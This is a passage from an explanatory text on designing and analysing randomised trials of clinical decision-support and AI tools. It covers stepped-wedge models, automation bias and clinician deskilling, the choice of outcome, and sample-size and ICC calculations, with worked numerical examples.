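Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, distinguish two comparisons. Reading along a row compares a cluster with itself before and after the switch, which is fair only if nothing else changed. Reading down a column compares clusters with and without the tool at the same time, which is fair if chance decided the order. Most analyses combine the two. The standard model, in the form that Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, examine, is:

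Y = μ + α + β + δZ + ε

Here Y is a patient's outcome and μ is the average in the first period. The cluster effect α allows for wards that always have sicker patients. The period effect β allows for changes that affect every cluster at once, such as a bad winter. As before, Z is 1 for shown advice and 0 for hidden advice, so δ is the treatment effect. The last term, ε, is the remaining variation between patients.

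Leaving out β can make a useless tool look beneficial. Suppose the tool has no effect on mortality, which falls everywhere by half a percentage point per period, from 10% in period 1 to 8% in period 5. Because most of the "hidden" cells are early and most of the "shown" cells are late, average mortality is 9.5% in the ten hidden cells and 8.5% in the ten shown cells. The tool therefore appears to save ten lives per 1,000 patients. Comparing clusters within each period correctly shows no effect. This mistake used to be common. A conference abstract by Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016), cites a review in which 67% of published stepped-wedge trials had not adjusted for such trends.

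Including β solves that problem, but the model still assumes that the tool has its full effect at once and keeps it. Kenny and colleagues showed that if the effect changes with exposure time, the time since a cluster switched, the estimate is a weighted sum of the effects after one period of use, two periods and so on. Some of the weights can be negative. If lasting differences between clusters account for half of the variation between their average outcomes in a period, the formula gives weights of 0.9, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.15 for the effects after one to four periods in the table's four-cluster design.

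Suppose staff need time to learn, and the tool prevents no deaths per 1,000 patients in a cluster's first period of use, two in the second, six in the third and ten in the fourth. The true average is 4.5. The model's expected estimate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.05 × 6 − 0.15 × 10, or −1.2, so a tool that saves lives appears to increase deaths. This happens because the model compares clusters that switched late with those that switched early. Mortality in cluster A keeps falling as its staff improve, but the model allows only a constant effect, so it attributes the continuing fall to a general trend. Cluster D then seems to do worse than the trend when it switches.

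Researchers can instead estimate a separate effect for each length of exposure and average them, as Kenny and colleagues propose. They can also leave out data from the first weeks after each switch. In simulations, *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) found that this reduced the bias but did not remove it when staff took up the tool slowly. The effect might also vary with the calendar, for example if a tool works better in winter for every cluster. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, showed that a model built for changes with exposure can estimate an effect with the wrong sign if the effect changes with the calendar, and vice versa.

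The choice of model also affected the estimates when *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) reanalysed PONDER-ICU, a trial in intensive care. A model with a separate effect for each exposure time gave negative estimates, while one that treated variation between exposure times as random gave much the same result as the constant-effect model. The paper advises against using a statistical test on the trial's data to choose the main model, so researchers have to choose one beforehand. Randomising half of the clusters to have the tool throughout and half to go without it avoids most of this difficulty.

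### Two stepped introductions

*A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial* (Dean, Vines and colleagues, 2022) reports an unusually large fall in deaths for a decision-support tool. The software, ePNa, advises emergency doctors on diagnosing pneumonia, whether to admit the patient and which antibiotic to give. Intermountain Healthcare, a health system based in Utah, introduced it at 16 hospitals grouped into six clusters, starting with one cluster in December 2017 and adding another every two months. Among 6,848 patients, 30-day mortality was 8.6% before the introduction and 4.8% after it. After adjustment for severity of illness, the odds of death were 38% lower (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79).

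The hospitals did not receive the tool in random order. The team had promised to start with those that had gone without it in an earlier study, which had found lower mortality with the tool. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that a stepped introduction in a chosen order has the weaknesses of any non-randomised comparison, and that it is difficult to know whether its result is right. There was less than one year of the three-year study when some hospitals had the tool and others did not, so the result depends heavily on comparing outcomes before and after its introduction. Dean and colleagues write that they included the scheduled introduction time to account for trends, but their published list of the model's terms includes season and not calendar period.

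The patients were also younger after the introduction, with a median age of 63 rather than 68, and fewer had heart or kidney disease. The researchers estimated that such differences would have lowered mortality by 1.4 percentage points, which leaves 2.4 points of the fall unexplained. When they used only the six months before and after each introduction, the odds ratio barely changed, at 0.64, which is evidence against a slow trend as the whole explanation. But care changed rather little for such a large fall in deaths. Patients got their first antibiotic less than nine minutes sooner, the share of prescriptions that matched the guideline rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and doctors used the tool for 67% of eligible patients. ePNa may well save lives, but the 38% estimate is probably too high.

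A trial at the University of Pennsylvania randomised the order in which groups of clinics began using an algorithm. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on 20,506 cancer patients in the trial. The algorithm identified those with at least a 10% risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received a weekly list of these patients and a text message on the morning of each appointment, suggesting a conversation about the patient's priorities and understanding of the illness. A weekly email also compared each clinician's record with that of colleagues. The first report of the trial, *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, lists 78 eligible clinicians in nine clinics, which the researchers combined into eight groups. After four weeks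 of usual care, the groups switched to the intervention in four steps, in random order.

Clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.4% of visits by high-risk patients before the switch and 13.5% after it, a raw odds ratio of 4.5. Adjusting for clinic group and period reduced the odds ratio to 2.62 (1.84 to 3.72), which is still a large effect. The adjusted estimate depends on the statistical model, because every clinic had the prompts by week 17 and the remaining 24 weeks had no control group. If the prompts took a few weeks to reach full effect, the adjustment for period may have removed some of their benefit as if it were a general trend, and 2.62 would be too low.

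The finding on treatment near death is less certain. The share of patients who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks of life was 10.4% before and 7.5% after, a raw odds ratio of about 0.7. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25, based on only 24 such patients in the control periods.

Conversations with patients the algorithm had not flagged also became more common, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits. Manz and colleagues call this a spillover, but some of it was intended, because the weekly emails covered all patients. If the researchers had randomised patients instead of clinics, clinicians would have changed their habits with control patients too, which would have hidden part of the effect.

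### When staff know the assignment before they enrol patients

If a trial randomises patients after they enrol, nobody can choose whom to enrol based on their group. In a cluster trial, staff usually know whether their ward has the tool, and this may bias which patients they enrol. Reviewers such as Ceccarelli and colleagues check cluster trials for this recruitment bias.

Suppose every ward has 40 patients with severe pneumonia, of whom ten die, and 60 with mild pneumonia, of whom three die. Staff with the new tool are keen to try it and enrol all 100, so 13% of their trial patients die. Staff without it enrol the 40 severe cases but only 20 of the mild ones, of whom one dies, so their mortality is 11 out of 60, or 18%. The tool seems to prevent about five deaths per 100 patients even though it has had no effect. In CoMET, admission staff could in principle have caused a similar bias by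 placing sicker new arrivals in display beds, although the protocol said that assignment should not influence the choice of room.

The best remedy is to include every patient admitted to the ward, or every patient at the first trigger, so that staff don't decide who enters the trial. Including patients at the first trigger can still bias a cluster trial, because nurses who know that an alert is running may measure vital signs more often, which gives the algorithm more chances to trigger. Researchers should therefore compare how many patients trigger in each group and how ill those patients are. Keeping future assignments secret also helps. In the Virginia trial, only the statistician and the technical staff who switched the displays knew the next assignment in advance.

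The best unit depends mainly on who receives the advice and how easily they could apply it to other patients:

| Kind of tool | Unit to randomise | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score or dose that clinicians could not work out themselves | Patient, at the first trigger | Patients competing for the same beds or staff |
| A reminder that clinicians soon learn, in clinics where one person handles the visit | Clinician | Colleagues sharing patients and tips |
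| A warning to a whole ward team | Ward | Too few wards, and patients who move between them |
| Advice that comes with training or a new response team | Hospital | Too few hospitals |
| Advice for brief visits to one department | Day or week | Staff remembering earlier advice |
| A tool that every site will get anyway | Ward or hospital, switching in random order | General trends, and effects that change with use |

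## What if clinicians change as they use the tool?

Nurses who have answered 200 sepsis warnings will respond to the next one differently than they did to the first. The effect of showing advice can therefore change during or after a trial, even though the software stays the same.

Clinicians may come to rely on the software too much, which is known as automation bias. At first they may check each warning against the patient, but after months of mostly sound advice they may act on warnings without checking and take the absence of a warning as proof that the patient is well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which inexperienced readers of mammograms were correct 79.7% of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The study shows how much damage reliance can do, but not that reliance grows with use.

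Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people stop paying attention to alerts. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a 2026 conference abstract from Montreal, reports what may be alert fatigue within a single working day. The software marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors using the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The comparison was not randomised, so something other than fatigue may explain the drop.

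Clinicians can also learn when to trust the tool. Nurses may notice that it overstates the risk from a fast pulse after surgery, discount those warnings and take the others more seriously.

### Four effects instead of one

Wang and Baiocchi compare clinicians with different histories of use to separate changes in the clinicians from the tool's initial effect. Suppose an algorithm advises doctors on whether patients with a fever need antibiotics. Doctors who have never used it decide correctly for 850 of 1,000 patients, and the algorithm alone would be right for 800. Doctors seeing the advice for the first time weigh it carefully, catch some of their own oversights and get 880 right. After a year they always accept it, so they get 800 right. If they then lose the advice, they get 820 right because they are out of practice.

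| Advice in months 1 to 11 | Advice in month 12 | Correct decisions per 1,000 in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 850 |
| hidden | shown | 880 |
| shown | shown | 800 |
| shown | hidden | 820 |

The four effects are differences between these rows:

- The **global effect** compares advice for every patient so far with advice for none: 800 − 850 = −50.
- The **immediate effect** compares seeing the advice for the first time with never seeing it: 880 − 850 = +30.
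- The **habituation effect** compares having had the advice all along with seeing it for the first time: 800 − 880 = −80.
- The **skilling effect** compares losing the advice after using it all along with never having had it: 820 − 850 = −30.

The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, here 30 − 80 = −50. A trial that ended after each doctor's first few patients would show 30 more correct decisions per 1,000 with the software. A hospital that bought the software because of that result would, a year later, have 50 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than without it.

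When the immediate and habituation effects have opposite signs, they can help researchers decide what to fix. If the tool does harm at first but improves with use, clinicians need practice before they use it on real patients, or a display that is easier to learn. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing advice only where clinicians are likely to need it. They also recommend interviewing the clinicians to learn why the benefit fades, which can't be determined from the signs alone. Researchers can also compare clinicians' decisions with the stored recommendations, because agreement rises over time when clinicians over-rely on the tool and falls when they ignore it.

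A tool's benefit can shrink for reasons other than repeated use. Suppose a tool adds 30 correct decisions per 1,000 in January and only 10 in December. If doctors who first see the advice in December also gain only 10, repeated use is not the cause. Perhaps all the doctors have become more experienced, or the patients have changed.

### When the same clinician sees both conditions

If a trial shows or hides the advice at random for each patient, the same doctor treats patients in both groups. Because the doctor has seen advice for only some earlier patients, they are less used to the tool when advice is shown than they would be in routine use. The tool has also already influenced them when they treat patients whose advice is hidden.

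In the antibiotic example, suppose the trial shows advice for half of the patients, and that habituation and loss of skill both grow in proportion to exposure. After a year, habituation has reduced doctors' correct decisions in the shown group from 880 per 1,000 to 840, and loss of skill has reduced those in the hidden group from 850 to 835. The tool therefore appears to add five correct decisions per 1,000. In routine use, with advice shown for every patient, habituation would be twice as large and doctors would make 800 correct decisions per 1,000, which is 50 fewer than before the tool was introduced.

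Wang and Baiocchi calculated the error for a simple model of each of the three patterns, assuming no change in decisions made without advice. In a long trial, all three results reduce to the same formula:

error in the estimated global effect = −(1 − p) × habituation effect

Here p is the share of patients for whom the advice is shown. When p is one half, the trial misses half of the habituation effect. If clinicians lost no skill, the trial in the example would estimate −10 instead of −50.

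The models are crude. The one for automation bias assumes that doctors are as likely to agree with wrong advice as with right advice. Under this assumption, a doctor can never do better than an algorithm that is right more than half the time, so growing reliance on such an algorithm always helps, and randomising each decision underestimates the benefit. In the antibiotic example, doctors start out better than the algorithm, so growing reliance does harm and randomising each decision overestimates the benefit. It also overestimates the benefit under the alert-fatigue model. That error is largest when the algorithm is right 75% of the time, because a more accurate algorithm causes less fatigue and ignoring a less accurate one does less harm.

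*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) had earlier described a related problem for decisions rather than outcomes. In one of its models, people who see advice often are more likely to follow it when they disagree. Suppose that following every recommendation would add 200 courses of antibiotics per 1,000 patients. Doctors new to the advice follow it in 30% of disagreements, and doctors who see it for every patient follow it in 70%. Showing the advice for every patient then adds 140 courses. In a trial that shows it for half of the patients, doctors follow it in 50% of disagreements, so the estimate is only 100.

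The opposite error occurs if clinicians can respond to only so many high-risk warnings and follow a smaller share as more arrive. A trial that shows half of the warnings then overestimates the effect of showing them all. Raji and Liu also model people who lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes. They simulated extra judges using the Dane County bail data and found that changing how much advice each judge saw could alter the estimated effect on decisions by up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These figures depend on the behaviour assumed in the simulation, so they show only that the error could be large.

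They also explain why Imai and colleagues could have missed such an influence in the original experiment. The test for it reshuffled which cases came with a printout, but every reshuffle still included a printout for about half of the cases, so the test could not detect a habit that depended on that share.

### Do doctors lose skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the hidden group can change a great deal. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had joined a trial in which detection software was switched on or off according to the date. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies with the software off and 25.3% of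 734 with it on.

Detection with the software was about three percentage points lower than it had been before the software arrived, even though the software seems to raise detection by about three points when only the later period is considered. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software because the doctors in them had become worse at detection without it.

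The six-point fall in unassisted detection (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as we would expect if chance had raised their earlier rates. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

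In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, because the software now does some of the searching. They see this as dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply to this letter and other critics, the Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating.

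A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment their detection rate was no better after the software period than before it. The study can't rule out a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also had no group that never used the software, so ordinary learning over several years could have hidden a loss.

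Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of skill that disappears once doctors stop using the software may matter little in the long term, but it would still bias a trial that keeps switching the software on and off. Three years of data from Japan also count against a lasting loss. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving in procedures without the software, while those with low rates showed no significant change.

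### Staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double-wedge trial. The ordinary stepped-wedge trial has staggered starts. Theirs adds staggered stops, as well as clinicians who have the tool throughout and clinicians who never have it. With four periods, it needs eight groups:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
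| Always on | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| Always off | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Start in period 2 | hidden | shown | shown | shown |
| Start in period 3 | hidden | hidden | shown | shown |
| Start in period 4 | hidden | hidden | hidden | shown |
| Stop in period 2 | shown | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Stop in period 3 | shown | shown | hidden | hidden |
| Stop in period 4 | shown | shown | shown | hidden |

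In period 3, the "always on" and "stop in period 4" groups have had the advice all along, and the "always off" and "start in period 4" groups have never had it. Comparing these two sets gives the global effect. Comparing clinicians who start in period 3, and so are seeing the advice for the first time, with those who have never had it gives the immediate effect. Comparing them with those who have always had it gives the habituation effect. Comparing clinicians who stop in period 3 with those who have never had the advice gives the skilling effect. Every comparison is within one period, so general trends over time do not distort it.

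Staggering the switches makes the estimate of the global effect less precise, because clinicians stop contributing to it once they switch. Under Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a four-period trial with 100 clinicians would assign about 18 to "always off", 15 to "always on", 39 to staggered starts and 28 to staggered stops. Only the 33 who never switch would contribute to the estimate in the last period, so its confidence interval would be about 75% wider than if all 100 had been split evenly between always on and always off. That simpler trial is better for a hospital that has few clinicians and only wants to know the global effect.

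Randomising each decision gives a more precise estimate, but of the wrong quantity. In simulations of automation bias, the double-wedge design had a smaller overall error than randomising each decision only with enough clinicians. It needed about 175 clinicians if full exposure raised agreement with the algorithm by 20 percentage points, 833 for a 10-point rise, and 3,678 for a 5-point rise.

The method assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial, that it gives a single recommendation for each decision, and that clinicians do not influence one another. LLMs can break the first two, because some adapt to the user and their advice is free text that depends on what the doctor asks. The third is doubtful on any ward where colleagues discuss the software or compete for the same beds. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites in that case, but a four-period trial would then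 need at least eight sites, and many more for a precise result.

Few trials have examined these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials from January 2023 to June 2026, just over half of them in medicine. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, yet only 51 trials (18.6%) examined how its effect changed with repeated use or what effect remained after it was removed. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials and extracted their data, which one researcher checked, so the count may be slightly off. The trials were also poorly suited to finding slow changes, because most (75.2%) were not run in real working conditions and the median number of decisions per person was 28, which a nurse on a busy ward could reach within days.

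## Which outcome should be measured, and how many patients are needed?

Whichever unit researchers randomise, they compare an outcome between two groups. For a sepsis alert, that could be the time to antibiotics, admission to intensive care or death within 30 days. The choice affects how many patients the trial needs and how much a good result would mean.

### Prescriptions, symptoms or deaths

Process measures are easy to collect, and they provide data on every patient. Every treated patient has a time to antibiotics, for example, whereas perhaps one in ten dies. But better care often doesn't measurably improve patients' health. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* (2011) reviewed 55 randomised trials. Of the 48 that measured what clinicians did, 52% found an improvement, compared with 31% of the 36 that measured patient outcomes. Part of that gap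 may be because the trials were too small to detect effects on patients.

Many studies measure only process outcomes. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing, but only about ten reported patient outcomes. Disappointing process results may also go unpublished. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) found statistical signs of this for time to antibiotics, but not for deaths.

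A process measure can still be the right main outcome when the goal is to change the process, for example to reduce antibiotic overuse. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, tested a tablet-based algorithm called ePOCT+, together with extra diagnostic tests and mentoring, at 40 Tanzanian health facilities. The two main outcomes were whether the child got an antibiotic and whether the child failed to improve or had an unplanned hospital stay within a week. If the trial had measured only prescribing, a tool that withheld antibiotics from children who needed them would have looked successful.

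Death is the most important outcome and the least open to dispute, but it is rare in most settings and a tool can prevent only some deaths. Researchers should also count deaths outside hospital, because a tool that leads doctors to send dying patients home or to a hospice sooner would reduce deaths in hospital without saving anyone.

A composite outcome counts a patient who has any one of several events, which gives the trial more events to compare. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) used one in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which tested an LLM at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. The LLM read the notes as clinicians wrote them and commented on the diagnosis and treatment. The main outcome was "treatment failure" within 14 days. This included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care,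 a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death.

Such a composite gives a lingering cough the same weight as a death. Of the 196 treatment failures in the Kenyan trial, at most 31 involved a hospital stay or a death. A composite that counts return visits can also penalise good advice. If the LLM prompts clinicians to tell patients to come back when they don't improve, care becomes safer but return visits rise. Researchers should therefore report each component separately. An outcome specific to one disease would not capture the LLM's value, because the LLM advises on almost any illness. Agweyu and colleagues regard the best choice of outcome as an open question.

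### When the tool changes what gets recorded

Alerts can increase recorded diagnoses, as the pooled studies of kidney alerts suggested, and this can make a good tool look harmful. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 patients develop kidney injury, and clinicians normally diagnose 40 of them. An alert prevents six cases and leads clinicians to diagnose 90% of the remaining 54, or about 49. Recorded cases then rise from 40 to 49, even though actual cases fall from 60 to 54.

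Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) deliberately measured this effect in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. Their algorithm analyses a heart tracing (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) and alerts doctors when the heart may be pumping weakly. Among 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan, doctors newly diagnosed a weak heart in 1.5% with the alert and 1.1% without it. Because the alert can't cause a weak heart, the extra diagnoses came from better detection, which was the aim. Deaths barely differed. Doctors ordered heart scans for about 17% of patients in both groups, but among flagged patients who had a scan, 34% had a weak heart in the alert group and 20% in the control group. Two groups can therefore have the same number of tests but differ in how likely doctors are to find disease.

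Measured sepsis rates are especially prone to bias, because researchers often identify sepsis in records by looking for a blood culture and antibiotics, and a sepsis alert prompts clinicians to order both.

An LLM can distort a process measure even more directly. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial could copy the model's suggestions into their notes. Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to notes from the LLM group, but they may have been rating the model's text as well as the clinician's care.

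Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, rank outcomes by how easily closer observation can distort them. They consider only death from any cause to be immune. Deaths from a particular cause come next, followed by emergencies such as a major stroke, and self-reported symptoms are the most vulnerable. They also consider routine records safer than study questionnaires, because knowing the treatment affects a record only if it changes what patients or clinicians do. This is weak reassurance for trials of decision support, which is meant to change what clinicians do.

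One remedy is to collect outcomes from outside the hospital's record, for example from a death register or by telephoning patients. Follow-up has to be the same in both groups. *Cheyne–Stokes respiration detected via CPAP devices as a digital biomarker* (2026) describes a study of alerts from breathing machines used for sleep apnoea. Patients with an alert had an ECG, a blood test and a heart scan, but researchers only read the records of the others. This difference may partly explain the higher rate of heart problems found after alerts.

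The choice of interviewer can affect the reported outcome. In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) tested ePOCT+ at 32 Rwandan health centres. When they could not reach a family by telephone, they sent a community health worker. The health workers reported far fewer children still ill than the callers did, and the researchers excluded the health workers' data.

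If an outcome requires judgement, the people judging it should not know the patient's group. In Kenya, research assistants unaware of the assignment called every patient on days 3 and 14. Two family doctors then independently reviewed each reported event, using a summary that omitted the clinician's group and the LLM's advice. A third doctor settled any disagreement that remained after discussion. Blinded review cannot recover events that nobody reported, so it works only if the groups are followed up equally.

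Researchers can also test for distortion with a negative control outcome, which the tool cannot affect but which doctors would find more often if they observed patients more closely. If a sepsis alert leads to more chest X-rays, doctors will record more harmless lung nodules as well as more pneumonia. A rise in nodules would suggest that some of the extra pneumonia was also found because of the additional X-rays. Both outcomes must be detected in the same way. Núñez and Matthews criticise a study of high blood potassium, which only a blood test can detect, for using bone fractures as its control. People with fractures seek care regardless of how often their blood is tested.

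### How many patients?

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of patients who have the outcome in the control group and the tool group, respectively. The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% risk of finding an effect when the tool has none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as assumed.

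For a cluster trial, researchers multiply n by the design effect. This depends on the intracluster correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. With m patients per cluster, Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, give it as:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

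The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians. Its planners assumed that the LLM would cut treatment failure from 2% to 1%, that the design effect would be 1.5 and that they would lose 10% of patients. The table reworks their calculation and repeats it for a smaller benefit.

| | Fall from 2% to 1% | Fall from 2% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per group, without clustering | 2,313 | 10,780 |
| After multiplying by 1.5 for clustering | 3,469 | 16,170 |
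| After dividing by 0.9 for losses | 3,855 | 17,967 |
| Both groups together | 7,710 | 35,934 |

The trial's target of 9,000 patients was therefore somewhat larger than the planned effect required, but detecting a fall in the failure rate to 1.5% would have taken about 36,000. Agweyu and colleagues partly attribute the limited precision to fewer events than expected, but the control group's failure rate was 2.0%, as planned. The assumption that on-screen advice could prevent half of all treatment failures was more doubtful.

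Rarer outcomes need still larger trials. About 0.4% of the Kenyan control group were hospitalized or died. Detecting a fall to 0.3% would take about 55,000 patients per group, even before accounting for clustering. Simulations for the trial similarly suggested it would need more than 100,000 patients in total, and the team decided not to extend it.

Planners can also misjudge the control group's rate. Tsai and colleagues expected doctors to diagnose a weak heart in 3% of control patients, and calculated that they needed 6,032 patients per group to detect a 32% increase. The actual rate was 1.1%, so they would have needed about 16,000 per group to detect the same increase. They still found a difference because the estimated increase was about 50%. But when a small trial finds a significant effect, the estimate is more likely to be too high, so the next team should not assume a 50% increase.

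*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of detecting an effect that doesn't exist, which would raise all of these sample sizes by about 70%. It also warns that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many patients as testing the main effect.

### Why the ICC matters so much

The Kenyan planners expected about 90 patients per clinician. A design effect of 1.5 then implies an ICC of 0.5 / 89, or about 0.006. Even an ICC of 0.02 would have raised the design effect to 2.8 and the total sample from 7,700 to 14,300.

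Process measures often have a much higher ICC than patient outcomes, because they depend on the habits of a clinic or ward. In the Tanzanian trial, the ICC was 0.004 for children's recovery and 0.3 for antibiotic prescribing. With 900 children per facility, the design effects are 4.6 and 271. For prescribing, 900 children from one facility provide about as much information as three children from separate facilities. Adding more children per facility would hardly help, because a cluster can never provide more information than 1/ICC independent patients. Kulinkina and colleagues had planned for an ICC of 0.025 for prescribing in Rwanda and found 0.29 to 0.37. Both trials detected a change in prescribing only because it was very large. In Tanzania, 23% of children got antibiotics with the tool and 70% without it.

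A small pilot is a poor guide to the ICC. A pilot by Tishkovskaya and colleagues, with 413 stroke patients in 12 clusters, gave an estimate of zero. They instead combined 34 estimates from 16 trials, giving more weight to those that experts judged most relevant.

### Diluted effects

A trial that compares only triggered patients can be much smaller than one that compares everyone. Suppose the tool triggers in 10% of admissions and cuts those patients' mortality from 10% to 8%, while 1% of the other patients die in both groups. Comparing only triggered patients requires about 3,200 per group, drawn from about 32,000 admissions per group. Across all admissions, mortality falls only from 1.9% to 1.7%, and detecting that difference requires about 69,000 patients per group.

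The trial of all admitted patients needs twice as many admissions as the trial of triggered patients because nearly half of the deaths occur among patients whom the tool cannot help. These deaths add random variation but no information about the benefit. Researchers would also have to follow more than 20 times as many patients. Clustering increases the sample size needed for both trials. For a given ICC, the increase is larger for the trial of all admitted patients because each ward has ten times as many admissions as triggered patients.

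In a trial of 15,965 patients, Lin, Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm, which warned doctors when an ECG suggested a high risk of death (*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, 2024). With the alert, the death rate over 90 days was 17% lower among all patients and 31% lower among those with a high-risk ECG. Researchers can instead enrol only patients the algorithm flags, which *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) calls more pragmatic.

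### What a null result means

"No significant difference" can mean that a tool has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect its effect. Suppose 8% of patients die in both groups. With 500 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 34 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 34 more, so the tool could be preventing many deaths or causing them. With 50,000 per group, the interval runs from about three fewer to three more, which rules out any large effect on deaths. Researchers should decide before the trial what benefit would justify using the tool, and then check whether the interval includes it.

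The Kenyan trial found no significant difference in treatment failure (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Halving a 2% failure rate would give an odds ratio of about 0.50, just outside that interval. But in a separate model, the interval for the difference ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which includes the ten fewer that the planners had hoped for. So a modest benefit is quite possible, though a very large one is unlikely.

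The trial provides much less information about rare harms. For hospital stays and deaths combined, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the LLM could have cut the odds by 70% or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety, and that they did not set a limit for acceptable harm in advance.

### Planning to show that a tool is safe enough

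A tool that reduces antibiotic use can be worthwhile without speeding up recovery, as long as it doesn't make patients much worse. Researchers can test this with a non-inferiority trial, in which they choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept. The tool passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase in harm is below that margin. To calculate the sample size, they substitute the margin for p₁ − p₂ in the formula. If mortality is 2% in both groups and the margin is half a percentage point, they need about 12,300 patients per group before adjusting for clustering.

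In Tanzania, Tan and colleagues expected 3% of children not to recover and accepted a relative increase of up to 30%, or nine more children per 1,000. They calculated that they needed 19 facilities and 17,100 children per group. The risk was 3% lower with the tool, with an interval from 15% lower to 10% higher, so the tool stayed well within the 30% limit.

The Rwandan trial used the same 30% margin, but 12.9% of control children had not recovered, so the margin allowed about 39 more sick children per 1,000. Among all children with follow-up data, the risk was 14% higher with the tool, with an interval from 2% to 26%. The tool passed because the whole interval was below 30%, even though children in the tool group did significantly worse. The researchers had not assigned the health centres at random, so sicker children in the tool group may explain the difference. Still, a margin stated only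 as a relative increase can allow a lot of harm when the outcome is common.

Here, an intention-to-treat analysis can make a harmful tool look acceptable, because it includes patients for whom clinicians did not use the tool, which makes the groups more alike. Excluding those patients would undermine the randomisation, so researchers usually report results with and without them and trust the result more when the two analyses agree, as they did in Tanzania.

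### When there are few clusters

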